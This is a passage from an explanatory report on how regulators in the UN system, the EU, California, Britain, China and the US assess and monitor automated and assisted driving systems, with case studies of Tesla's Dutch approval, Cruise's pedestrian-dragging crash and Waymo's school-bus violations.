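UN Regulation No. 157 could set a formula for cut-ins because it covers only one function on one kind of road. No. 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheelers, on any road their makers choose, so a fixed set of tests would leave out much of what these vehicles do. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the British firm Shoosmiths, writes that no single method is sufficient to validate these systems, so regulators expect several kinds of evidence. NHTSA acknowledged in 2025 that the data and methods for setting performance standards did not yet exist.

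The drafters also had to write rules for countries that approve vehicles in different ways. In Europe, a manufacturer can submit its safety case to an authority before sale, while in the United States it can keep the safety case on file until a regulator asks for it. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the international carmakers' association praised the drafts for bridging the two treaties and their certification systems.

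This flexibility makes decisions less predictable, since two competent authorities can disagree about the same case. Under the 1958 treaty, other countries would normally have to accept an approval granted by any one authority, so a maker has a reason to apply where it expects the easiest review. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Switzerland asked in January whether the draft's requirements for authorities' expertise also applied to countries that only receive an approval. The UK delegate replied that they applied only to the authority that grants it. The other countries therefore depend on that authority's competence.

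The UN's working party on automated vehicles has prepared a guidance document to make decisions more consistent. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it submitted the text, dated November 13, 2026, to the World Forum's session of November 16 to 20. The May draft set explanations and examples beside the regulation's wording and added no obligations. Authorities, manufacturers and inspection bodies can use the guidance to compare their interpretations, but they don't have to agree on one.

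Governments have already found problems in the regulation. A British paper posted on GlobalAutoRegs identifies requirements that no assessment provision covers, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Another paper considers whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the car. This would avoid reassessing the same system in every model, but the supplier might withhold information, so the carmaker couldn't inspect all the evidence in its safety case.

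Japan has raised a harder problem with end-to-end systems, which may not have separate parts for detecting a pedestrian and deciding to brake. In a conventional design, the maker can make claims about each part and test it separately. Without separate parts, the maker has to rely more on tests of the complete vehicle and may be unable to find out which step went wrong after a crash. Japan proposed that governments identify the main issues first and then decide whether these systems need special requirements.

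### California, Britain and China

California's 2026 rules require a company to meet the mileage minimums and submit a safety case with its permit application. The DMV can ask outside experts to help review the case. It decides whether a particular company may operate in California, whereas approval under No. 185 covers a type of vehicle and would normally be valid in many countries. The DMV can therefore consider the specific streets and fleet, and allow a small service first if parts of the case are still weak.

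Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must set safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The act also makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information or supply false information, which gives them a strong reason to include bad results in a safety case. When Gardner reviewed the act in July 2026, the government still had to write the detailed regulations. He expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements.

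| Rules | Who reviews the safety case | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A type-approval authority | Objection period open until the end of January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | An assessor, depending on national law | Approved, but not binding until a country adopts it |
| California | The DMV, with outside experts if it wants them | In force |
| Great Britain | The details depend on further regulations | Act passed in 2024; detailed rules still to come |

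China plans to combine a safety case with fixed tests. Its industry ministry has finished drafting a mandatory national standard, according to *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标* (刘, 2026), a report in National Business Daily. The draft covers the core of UN global technical regulation No. 26 and adds uniform test scenarios and more detailed requirements for Level 3 and 4 systems. The fixed scenarios set the same minimum standard for every vehicle, and the safety case covers dangers outside those scenarios.

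The United States is unlikely to adopt No. 26 as it stands. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that can't incorporate a global regulation must give the reason in writing. Safety cases rely on judgement, so they fit poorly into self-certification. The Alliance suggested that a separate regulation on documents and audits would suit them better. NHTSA has proposed a chapter on safety cases in its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027.

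### The Nimrod review

In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger of fuel leaking onto a hot pipe. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without properly reading the reports.

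Anyone who writes a safety case is open to bias. Their task is to show that the machine is safe, and their employer usually wants to sell it, so they are likely to look for supporting evidence. A planned launch date adds to the pressure at a driverless-car company. A diagram can make the problem worse if it shows weak and strong evidence in boxes of the same size.

One remedy is to make the authors search for reasons why each claim might be false. Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, records these doubts as "defeaters". For the pedestrian crossing, a defeater might be that the vision system fails to recognise a person pushing a bicycle. The authors have to answer it with evidence, change the car, or leave the doubt visible to reviewers. Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk case" to focus attention on danger.

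These methods can also create more paperwork. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which builds on Assurance 2.0, includes a template in which a test analyst's résumé supports a claim about who designs the tests, and a check report supports a second claim that the analyst meets the competence criteria. The check is reasonable because untrained testers produce bad evidence. But a case with hundreds of such entries takes a long time to read, and a reviewer may overlook a test that the car failed.

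American companies have another reason to leave doubts out of their safety cases. The Alliance warns that plaintiffs could obtain the documents, and it wants to prevent internal analyses from being used as admissions. Engineers may well write less frankly if they expect a lawyer to read their work after a crash. But complete protection would deprive injured people of some of the best evidence that a company knew about a danger. Penalties for concealment, like those in the British act, encourage frankness while still letting injured people use the documents.

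### Putting a number on confidence

The probability that a whole safety case is correct depends on how errors in its claims are related, as well as on how likely each claim is to be true. Suppose a case needs 50 claims to be true, and experts are 99% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 50 are true is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. If no two of them can be false together, it is 50%. If a single shared mistake would make them all false, and nothing else could make any of them false, it is 99%.

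A false claim doesn't always make the car dangerous, because another safeguard may still work. But the calculation leaves out claims that nobody thought to write. In the crossing example, an expert could be 99% confident in all three claims without having considered the remote assistant.

Some of the individual estimates also have much better evidence behind them than others. Confidence that a backup brake will work can come from years of records on similar parts, while confidence that a learned vision system will recognise every pedestrian is mostly opinion. A reviewer learns more from a list of the weakest claims, and what would happen if each were false, than from one overall percentage.

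### Who checks the case

The Alliance argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that No. 26 requires. Its members have an interest in lighter review, but the concern is reasonable. An assessor needs to understand machine learning, braking hardware, simulation and statistics, and people with that knowledge can often earn more at the companies. Governments agree that they have much to learn. In September 2026 the UN working party set up workshops for them to compare how they apply the new rules, and the first took place in October.

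Independent assessors can supply some of that expertise. In its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, asks regulators to check whether competent, independent auditors have approved the applicant's safety case. The Alliance would also allow reviewers from a separate part of the same company, which would make it easier to protect trade secrets. These reviewers know the system well, but they work for the same company as the people they criticise. An outside firm is freer to criticise, though it may depend on the manufacturer for future work.

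The Nimrod's adviser was independent of the manufacturer and still failed, so the regulator also needs to know what the assessor did. It can ask which raw test results the assessor examined, which claims they challenged and what the company changed as a result. A regulator with a small staff can pick a few claims where a mistake would be deadly and trace each one back to the original data. It can also run its own test to confirm a result, such as one that recreates the person with the bicycle at night.

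### Indicators that reopen the case

Even an honest and well-reviewed safety case can go out of date, because software, streets and people's behaviour change. UL 4600 therefore links claims to safety performance indicators, measurements that can show a claim is no longer true. At the crossing, the company might count how often a car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for a pedestrian. If its safety case assumes this happens no more than once in 10,000 crossings and the fleet's actual rate is ten times that, the company has to find out why and reconsider the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

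The European Commission presented research on such indicators in October 2026, using SHRP2, a large American study of human driving. The data included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving picked at random, a measure based on the gap to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Crashes are so rare that most alerts would still come from normal driving, so the measure is better suited to spotting a change across a fleet than to judging a single event. The data also come from human drivers, and automated cars may crash in different ways.

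Indicators work only if somebody acts on them. If the maker sets the threshold for reopening the safety case, it can set it so high that the case never reopens, so the authority should agree to the threshold before launch. The maker also needs a plan for a fault that affects every vehicle at once. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission has proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for such faults to the UN rules.

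## Exemptions for systems that do not fit the rules

A safety case lets the maker choose how to show that a vehicle is safe. Most vehicle rules instead prescribe particular equipment or behaviour, so a product that works differently can break them without being dangerous. Its maker can redesign it, wait for new rules or ask for an exemption. In Europe, Tesla has used an exemption to get its driving software approved. American exemptions for driverless cars mostly concern missing equipment, such as steering wheels and pedals.

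### Why Tesla's software did not fit

On April 10, 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, became the first in Europe to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. The software steers, brakes and accelerates on many kinds of road while the driver watches, which makes it a Level 2 system. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately.

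Driver control assistance systems normally have to meet UN Regulation No. 171. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a set of slides from June 2026, gives the RDW's two reasons why an end-to-end system may not meet all of it. It is sometimes impractical to hold such a system to specific limits, and traditional tests assume that the system will behave the same way each time.

Engineers can write a limit, such as a minimum gap for changing lanes, into the part of a conventional system that plans the car's movements, but an end-to-end model may have no such part.

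Passing a test once also proves less about a system whose behaviour varies. Testers would need 59 successful attempts in a row to rule out a failure rate of one in 20 with 95% confidence.

Some of the differences from the rules are unrelated to how the model works. Traficom, the Finnish transport authority, points out that the driver doesn't have to be physically involved in driving at all times, whereas existing rules allow hands-free assistance only on motorways. The car may also adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic in a way those rules don't allow.

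### What Article 39 asks for

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, covers new technologies that are incompatible with existing rules. The maker must explain the incompatibility, describe the effects on safety and the environment, and present test results. The results must prove that the vehicle offers "at least an equivalent level of safety and environmental protection" to the requirements it doesn't meet. The approval is initially valid only in the country that grants it, though other EU countries may accept it. Ford used this route for BlueCruise, its hands-free system for motorways, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

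Like substantial equivalence for medical devices, Article 39 compares a new product with something regulators already accept, in this case the protection that a rule provides. For example, keeping a hand on the wheel shortens the time a driver needs to correct the car's steering. If a hands-free driver takes half a second longer, a car at 50 km/h travels another 7 metres before the driver corrects it. Tesla instead uses sensors to check that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel. Drivers who don't pay attention get warnings and eventually a temporary lockout.

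An experiment comparing how drivers respond to sudden errors with and without their hands on the wheel would provide the most direct evidence of equivalence. The RDW has not published results from such an experiment. Crash data could also support the claim, but only after much more driving.

### The evidence behind the Dutch approval

The RDW's slides describe a general procedure for end-to-end systems. It starts with an audit of the maker's safety management and a review of the system's safety concept, continues with checks on simulation tools and with tests on tracks and public roads, and ends with a final review. The RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gives the amount of testing done for Tesla's system.

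| Evidence | What the RDW reports | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Management audit | A comprehensive audit across the organisation | The maker has ways to find and correct faults |
| Simulation checks | An assessment of the maker's simulation tools | Simulated results are realistic enough to use |
| The RDW's own tests | More than 1,000 runs and 3,000 hours, on tracks and roads | The system handles the situations tested |
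| Driving data | 1.8 million km in Europe with the system | Common problems are rare enough |
| Comparison | Test cars with the system against recent Teslas without it | The system doesn't make frequent kinds of incident more common |
| Monitoring | Monthly reports from Tesla, instead of the usual annual ones | Problems that appear with ordinary customers |

A thousand runs would reveal gross faults, but they are weaker evidence about each situation when divided among many. If the RDW had spread them evenly over 50 situations, each would have had 20 runs, and a system that failed one run in 20 would complete all 20 about 36% of the time. The agency hasn't published its list of situations or the number of runs the system failed.

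The RDW mentions the 1.8 million kilometres when describing its own tests, but most of that distance must have come from elsewhere, because covering it in 3,000 hours would require an average speed of 600 km/h. The RDW says that it used Tesla's data, validated how Tesla collected them and had its own experts review the statistical analysis. That is a real check on the numbers, though it is not the same as the RDW driving the distance itself. *EU Regulators Skeptical of Tesla FSD After Dutch Approval* gives a slightly lower total of 1.6 million kilometres and also reports 13,000 rides with customers on board.

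The comparison with other Teslas was well chosen. The cars without the system were recent models that met European safety rules, so they already had automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. The comparison could therefore show whether the system adds anything to those features. The result would still depend on who drove the cars and where. Customers couldn't yet use the system on European roads, so the people supervising it were probably more alert than ordinary owners.

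The test distance of 1.8 million kilometres was also short for comparing crashes. Suppose recent Teslas without the system average one injury crash every 2 million kilometres. Test cars that were just as safe would have a 41% chance of covering the test distance without an injury crash, and cars with twice the injury crash rate would have a 17% chance. The RDW may have compared more frequent events, such as hard braking, but it didn't name the measures or give the results in its explanation.

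### What the kilometres can rule out

In June, the RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". The RDW didn't define a relevant incident or say whether the system was switched on for the whole distance.

If no event of a certain kind occurred in 1.8 million kilometres, the 3/n rule puts its highest plausible rate at 1.7 per million kilometres. For 24 million kilometres, the limit is 0.125 per million, or one event every 8 million kilometres. How reassuring these limits are depends on the missing definition. The table below shows how many deaths, injuries and serious-injury crashes human drivers would have over the same distances at the American rates used earlier.

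| If "relevant incident" means | Expected in 1.8 million km | Expected in 24 million km | Chance of none in 24 million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.9 | 11 | Below 0.1% |
| A crash with a serious injury | 0.2 | 3.1 | 4% |
| A death | 0.01 | 0.16 | 85% |

Driving 24 million kilometres without any injury would therefore be strong evidence that drivers using the system did better than the American average. Driving that far without a death would be very weak evidence, because average drivers would probably do the same. The injury and death rates cover all American roads, while the serious-injury rate comes from the city streets where Waymo operates. Dutch drivers in new cars would probably have fewer injuries, serious injuries and deaths than these rates imply, so the record is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

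A narrower meaning is possible. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports that an RDW manager said in late November that the agency had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident since April. On that reading, there could have been crashes that the RDW judged not to be the system's fault, or not serious enough to act on. The RDW could settle the matter by publishing the number of crashes by severity, including those in which the driver took over just before impact.

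### A record of two drivers

The RDW stresses that a car with this system is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. All of its road evidence therefore concerns the driver and the software together.

Better software can make the combination of software and driver less safe. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 kilometres, and the driver fails to correct one mistake in 1,000. If every uncorrected mistake causes a crash, the car crashes once every million kilometres. The next version makes half as many mistakes, but the driver has learned to trust it and fails to correct one in 200. The car then crashes once every 400,000 kilometres.

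The system's safety therefore depends heavily on how drivers' attention changes over months. By June, the Dutch cars had driven an average of about 600 kilometres each since the approval, which is too little to show how long use affects their drivers' attention. Monthly reports could eventually show this if they include how often drivers ignore warnings and how quickly they take over, and if the RDW follows the same drivers over time.

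The RDW bases its main safety claim on driver monitoring. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because the system monitors the driver continuously and strictly. By June it claimed, for the same reason, only that the system was "at least as safe". The later wording is closer to what Article 39 requires. Neither statement compares the software with a human driver, and neither would justify removing the driver.

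### Objections from safety researchers

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, sent the RDW nine questions six days after the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) disputes the agency's statement that correct use of the system improves road safety. According to ETSC, research has found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents more crashes than the emergency braking and lane-keeping features that new cars must have.

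The words "correct use" also exclude much of the danger. ETSC asked how the RDW had assessed drivers who come to rely on the system too much over days, weeks or months, and how well the sensors detect a driver holding a phone. It also asked for measurements of hands-free drivers' reaction times, and cited a March 2026 finding by American crash investigators that overreliance on assisted driving had contributed to two fatal crashes. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* says the system in those crashes was Ford's BlueCruise, which several European countries had already approved, and that Europe has no equivalent body to investigate such crashes.

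In its general explanation in June, the RDW answered some of these questions. It described tests in busy cities and extreme weather, and confirmed that it was monitoring the cars in use. It gave no reaction times, no error rate for the driver monitoring and no result from the comparison with other Teslas.

ETSC also asked about American investigations into cars that ran red lights and into whether the software warns drivers when glare or something else degrades its cameras. The RDW had said in April that the American and European versions are not comparable. Even if they aren't, the European version could have the same faults. Good American crash figures also can't support a European approval if the versions differ that much.

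Tesla had supplied such figures in its first letter to the RDW, in November 2024, which linked to the company's safety report, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). Tesla claimed that its system was up to ten times safer than human drivers. It compared crashes that opened an airbag in its own cars with American statistics that include milder crashes, and its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is much older. Ten of the 11 researchers Reuters consulted called the figures misleading marketing, according to Gore-Langton's *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026).

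The Dutch infrastructure minister told parliament that these statistics "played no part" in the RDW's positive assessment, and refused to reopen the approval. The RDW acknowledged relying partly on data from Tesla (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). Both statements can be true if the RDW used Tesla's European driving data but not its American claims, as the agency's explanation suggests.

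Outsiders can't check this because Dutch and other European authorities were withholding the safety data, as Kirkham and Mannes (2026) found in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*. In April 2025, Tesla asked the RDW to confirm that it would "never" release documents about the system, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026), a Chinese summary of their reporting. The RDW said it had decided for itself to protect Tesla's trade secrets. Authorities in six other countries, including Germany, also refused to publish the test data.

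Tesla also pressed the RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to emails described in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). Companies often argue with regulators about the scope and cost of tests, and Tesla's pressure doesn't show that the RDW gave in. But that pressure makes the agency's assurance a poor substitute for published results. The RDW could release the number of failures in each kind of test and the crash rates in its comparison without revealing how Tesla's model works.

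### The speed margin and the EU vote

The Dutch approval originally let drivers set the software to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which allowed 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. On November 3, 2026, the RDW approved a reduction to 10%, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). The margin also resets to zero whenever the car starts, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026).

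This is a large change for anyone who steps into the road. A car needs about 43 metres to stop from 75 km/h and about 25 metres from 55 km/h, assuming the 0.35-second reaction time and 6 m/s² braking used in the UN cut-in formula. Further restrictions followed on November 16, including a requirement to keep hands on the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*).

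The RDW concluded that the November 3 changes would not harm how the system works, and that its approval remained valid without amendment. Tesla made the changes after pressure from France, Germany and other countries whose votes it needed. Germany had made its support conditional on the lower margin and a new name for the software. After months of testing, the RDW had accepted a setting that other governments considered unsafe. Testing can show how reliably a car follows a chosen speed, but someone still has to decide which speeds are acceptable.

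By late November, 11 other EU countries had accepted the Dutch approval. Approval for the whole EU requires a vote in the Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles, where at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must agree. France and Germany together have about a third of that population, so they and a few smaller countries could have blocked the proposal.

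The committee held no vote at its first two meetings on the subject, and the European Commission postponed the next meeting to December 15, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The draft agenda lists a possible vote for the first time, according to Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026). France's transport minister said on December 4 that the country would vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. The Commission still wanted further safety changes before EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

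If the countries reject the system, the national approvals will lapse. If they accept it, Article 40 of the same law requires the Commission to start adapting the rules to the new technology. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that a closed meeting about one product would in effect decide the future of assisted driving in Europe. The objection is fair, because Article 39 allows a new technology on the road before anyone has written rules for it, and the case for those rules will then rest partly on test results that the public can't read.

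### American exemptions for missing controls

American law also allows exemptions, but usually for a vehicle's equipment rather than its driving software. No federal standard covers how well software drives, so a company needs no exemption to use an end-to-end model. It may need one to leave out the brake pedal, for example, because the federal braking standard has long required a foot control for the main brakes.

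A maker can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption on several grounds, including that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that meet the standards. The law has limited each maker to 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12 months, and has usually limited each exemption to two years. NHTSA can also attach conditions. When it exempted Nuro's delivery vehicle in 2020, it required the company to report on how the driving system performed and to inform the communities where the vehicles would run.

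Zoox at first certified its own robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA investigated whether it was entitled to do so. The agency closed that investigation in August 2025, when it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations. The exemption required Zoox to remove or cover any statement that its vehicles met all the federal standards. NHTSA granted Zoox a broader exemption in 2026.

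Tesla sought no exemption for the Cybercab, which has no manual controls either, and instead certified the car on its own. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions in an audit it opened on September 3, 2026. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's reply contains no information. NHTSA may have enough to judge the certification, but nobody outside the agency and the company can assess Tesla's reasoning.

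| Vehicle or system | Problem with the rules | Who judged it before use | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's supervised software, Netherlands | Hands-free driving and other behaviour outside UN Regulation No. 171 | The RDW | Is it as safe as the requirements it doesn't meet? |
| Zoox robotaxi, US | No manual controls | NHTSA | Is an exemption justified despite the missing equipment? |
| Tesla Cybercab, US | No manual controls | Tesla | Does the car meet the standards as written? |

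Hardware equivalence is comparatively easy to test. Engineers can measure whether a car stops in the same distance when a computer applies the brakes as when a driver does, and they can check that a camera covers the area a mirror would show. These tests do not show whether the computer will brake for a child or recognise a cyclist in the camera image. That requires evidence about driving, such as scenario tests and crash rates.

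When NHTSA considers an exemption, it can ask for evidence of how the vehicle drives, because it has to weigh the vehicle's safety and the public interest. It may soon have fewer chances to ask, because in September 2025 it announced plans to amend its standards on gear selection, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lights for vehicles without manual controls. The changes make sense, since a car with no human driver has little use for a defroster that keeps the driver's view clear. But a maker that no longer needs an exemption is also free of its limits on vehicle numbers and its reporting conditions. Unless NHTSA completes its planned standard for automated driving first, the changes would let more driverless cars onto the road without federal review of how they drive.

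## Incident reports, recalls and software updates after approval

When no regulator reviews how a car drives before launch, regulators depend on what they learn afterwards. Even a careful review misses some faults that appear only when a large fleet meets situations nobody tested, or when remote staff, passengers and the police become involved in the service. In-service monitoring, the collection and reporting of safety data after approval, can catch these faults if someone notices them and the company reports them honestly.

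### The American crash-reporting order

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The order applies only to the companies it names, not to car owners. In May 2026 it named 106 companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) or make Level 2 driver assistance systems. A crash on a public road counts if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The company must report the crash without waiting to verify it, even if its only information comes from a news story or a lawsuit.

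NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, sets these deadlines, counted from when the company learns of the crash:

| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an opened airbag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Five days | No report |
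| Only property damage, above $1,000 | The 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | The 15th of the next month, if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

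NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment changed only the filing system (NHTSA, 2021). The second added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and redefined when a system counts as "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The third abolished the one-day reports for serious crashes and introduced the $1,000 threshold, which excluded many cases in which another driver bumped into a stationary robotaxi. A fall in reports after June 2025 may therefore reflect the new threshold rather than safer cars.

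Several organisations asked for more data when NHTSA sought to renew the order. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA declined to collect mileage or near misses, or to require independent verification, mainly because of the burden on companies. It describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare manufacturers, and says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. This is a reasonable way to find defects, because a single report of a car dragging someone justifies an investigation however far the fleet has driven. But it leaves outsiders without crash rates for most companies.

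The counts also depend on which crashes each company learns about. A robotaxi sends data to its operator after a crash, while the maker of a car without a data link may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. A well-connected fleet can therefore appear to have more crashes simply because more of them are reported. NHTSA also found that companies had sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa.

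The order counts an event as a crash only if it involves a physical impact. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus or blocks a fire engine without any collision, the company does not have to report it under the order.

### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

Cruise was already under restrictions in October 2023. In August, one of its robotaxis had failed to yield to a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, and the two collided. The California DMV responded by limiting the number of cars Cruise could run.

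Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, reconstructs a San Francisco crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. On the evening of October 2, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green, and a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the signal. Both cars accelerated. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's lane.

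The robotaxi's software had been tracking the woman and the Nissan, but it could not predict that a collision between them would change her path. The software lost track of her, and the car braked about half a second late and hit her at 18.6 mph. If it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would have had just enough room to stop. The car stopped with the woman underneath. The software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was programmed to pull out of traffic. It moved again almost immediately, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them. She survived with severe injuries.

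The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to bring it to a minimal risk condition. Cruise's staff at first considered the scenario unrealistic, so tests based on their judgement would probably have left it out. The company kept its cars running the next day, citing its overall safety record and calling the event an "edge case".

By 3:45 that morning, at least 100 Cruise employees had been told of the dragging. Later that day, Cruise showed a video to the DMV and the California Highway Patrol. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the vehicle first stopped, and Cruise did not mention any further movement. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) it had shown the complete video several times, but the Highway Patrol supported the DMV's account. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on October 13.

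On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. The grounds listed in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) included that the vehicles were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, although the form asks for post-crash details. NHTSA had the full video from October 3. Cruise had tried to play it in a call that morning, but the part with the dragging failed to play, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024). NHTSA receives thousands of reports and relies on them to decide which crashes to examine, so a false report can hide an event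 even when the agency has the video.

A month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update (Fortune, 2024). It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) quotes the company's outside investigators, who blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

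NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) also required Cruise to report its mileage by postal area, its important software updates and its known traffic violations every 90 days. The standing order requires no company to report any of these. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024, before the reports could provide much information.

### Waymo and the school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, past the extended stop arm, near children who were getting off. The car hit nobody. NHTSA learned of the incident from the news, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened its investigation on October 17. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably already happened.

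Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 bus-passing violations by Waymo cars in autumn 2025, including one in which the car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing. Five came after Waymo wrote to reassure the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025). Education Week (2026) reported that school districts in Austin and another city asked the company not to offer rides at pick-up and drop-off times.

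Waymo declined to suspend service in Austin. It said that an update completed on November 17 had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On December 10 it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update, as is common with software recalls. The company chooses and installs the fix without needing NHTSA's approval first.

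The violations continued, and the Austin district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report by the federal crash investigators, describes one on January 12. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

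In that case the car had stopped correctly and sent a request for help, and the human assistant made the mistake. Updating the car's software might not prevent another mistake like it. Waymo would also have to change how it trains its assistants, what they can see, or whether their answer can let a car pass a school bus with its stop arm out.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry on November 6, 2026, into whether Waymo's recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of the company's fleet (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*). Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*).

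Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's total number of incidents is confidential. In Austin, most of the violations counted by mid-January came before the fix or within days of it, so NHTSA probably knows of later incidents, or of some that no school recorded.

Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because a citation requires a camera or an officer at the scene, and schools were closed for part of that time. Waymo could provide better evidence by reporting from its logs how many stopped school buses its cars have met since the last change and how many they passed. If they met 1,000 and passed none, the failure rate would be below 0.3% per bus by the 3/n rule.

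### Why a low crash rate did not reveal the fault

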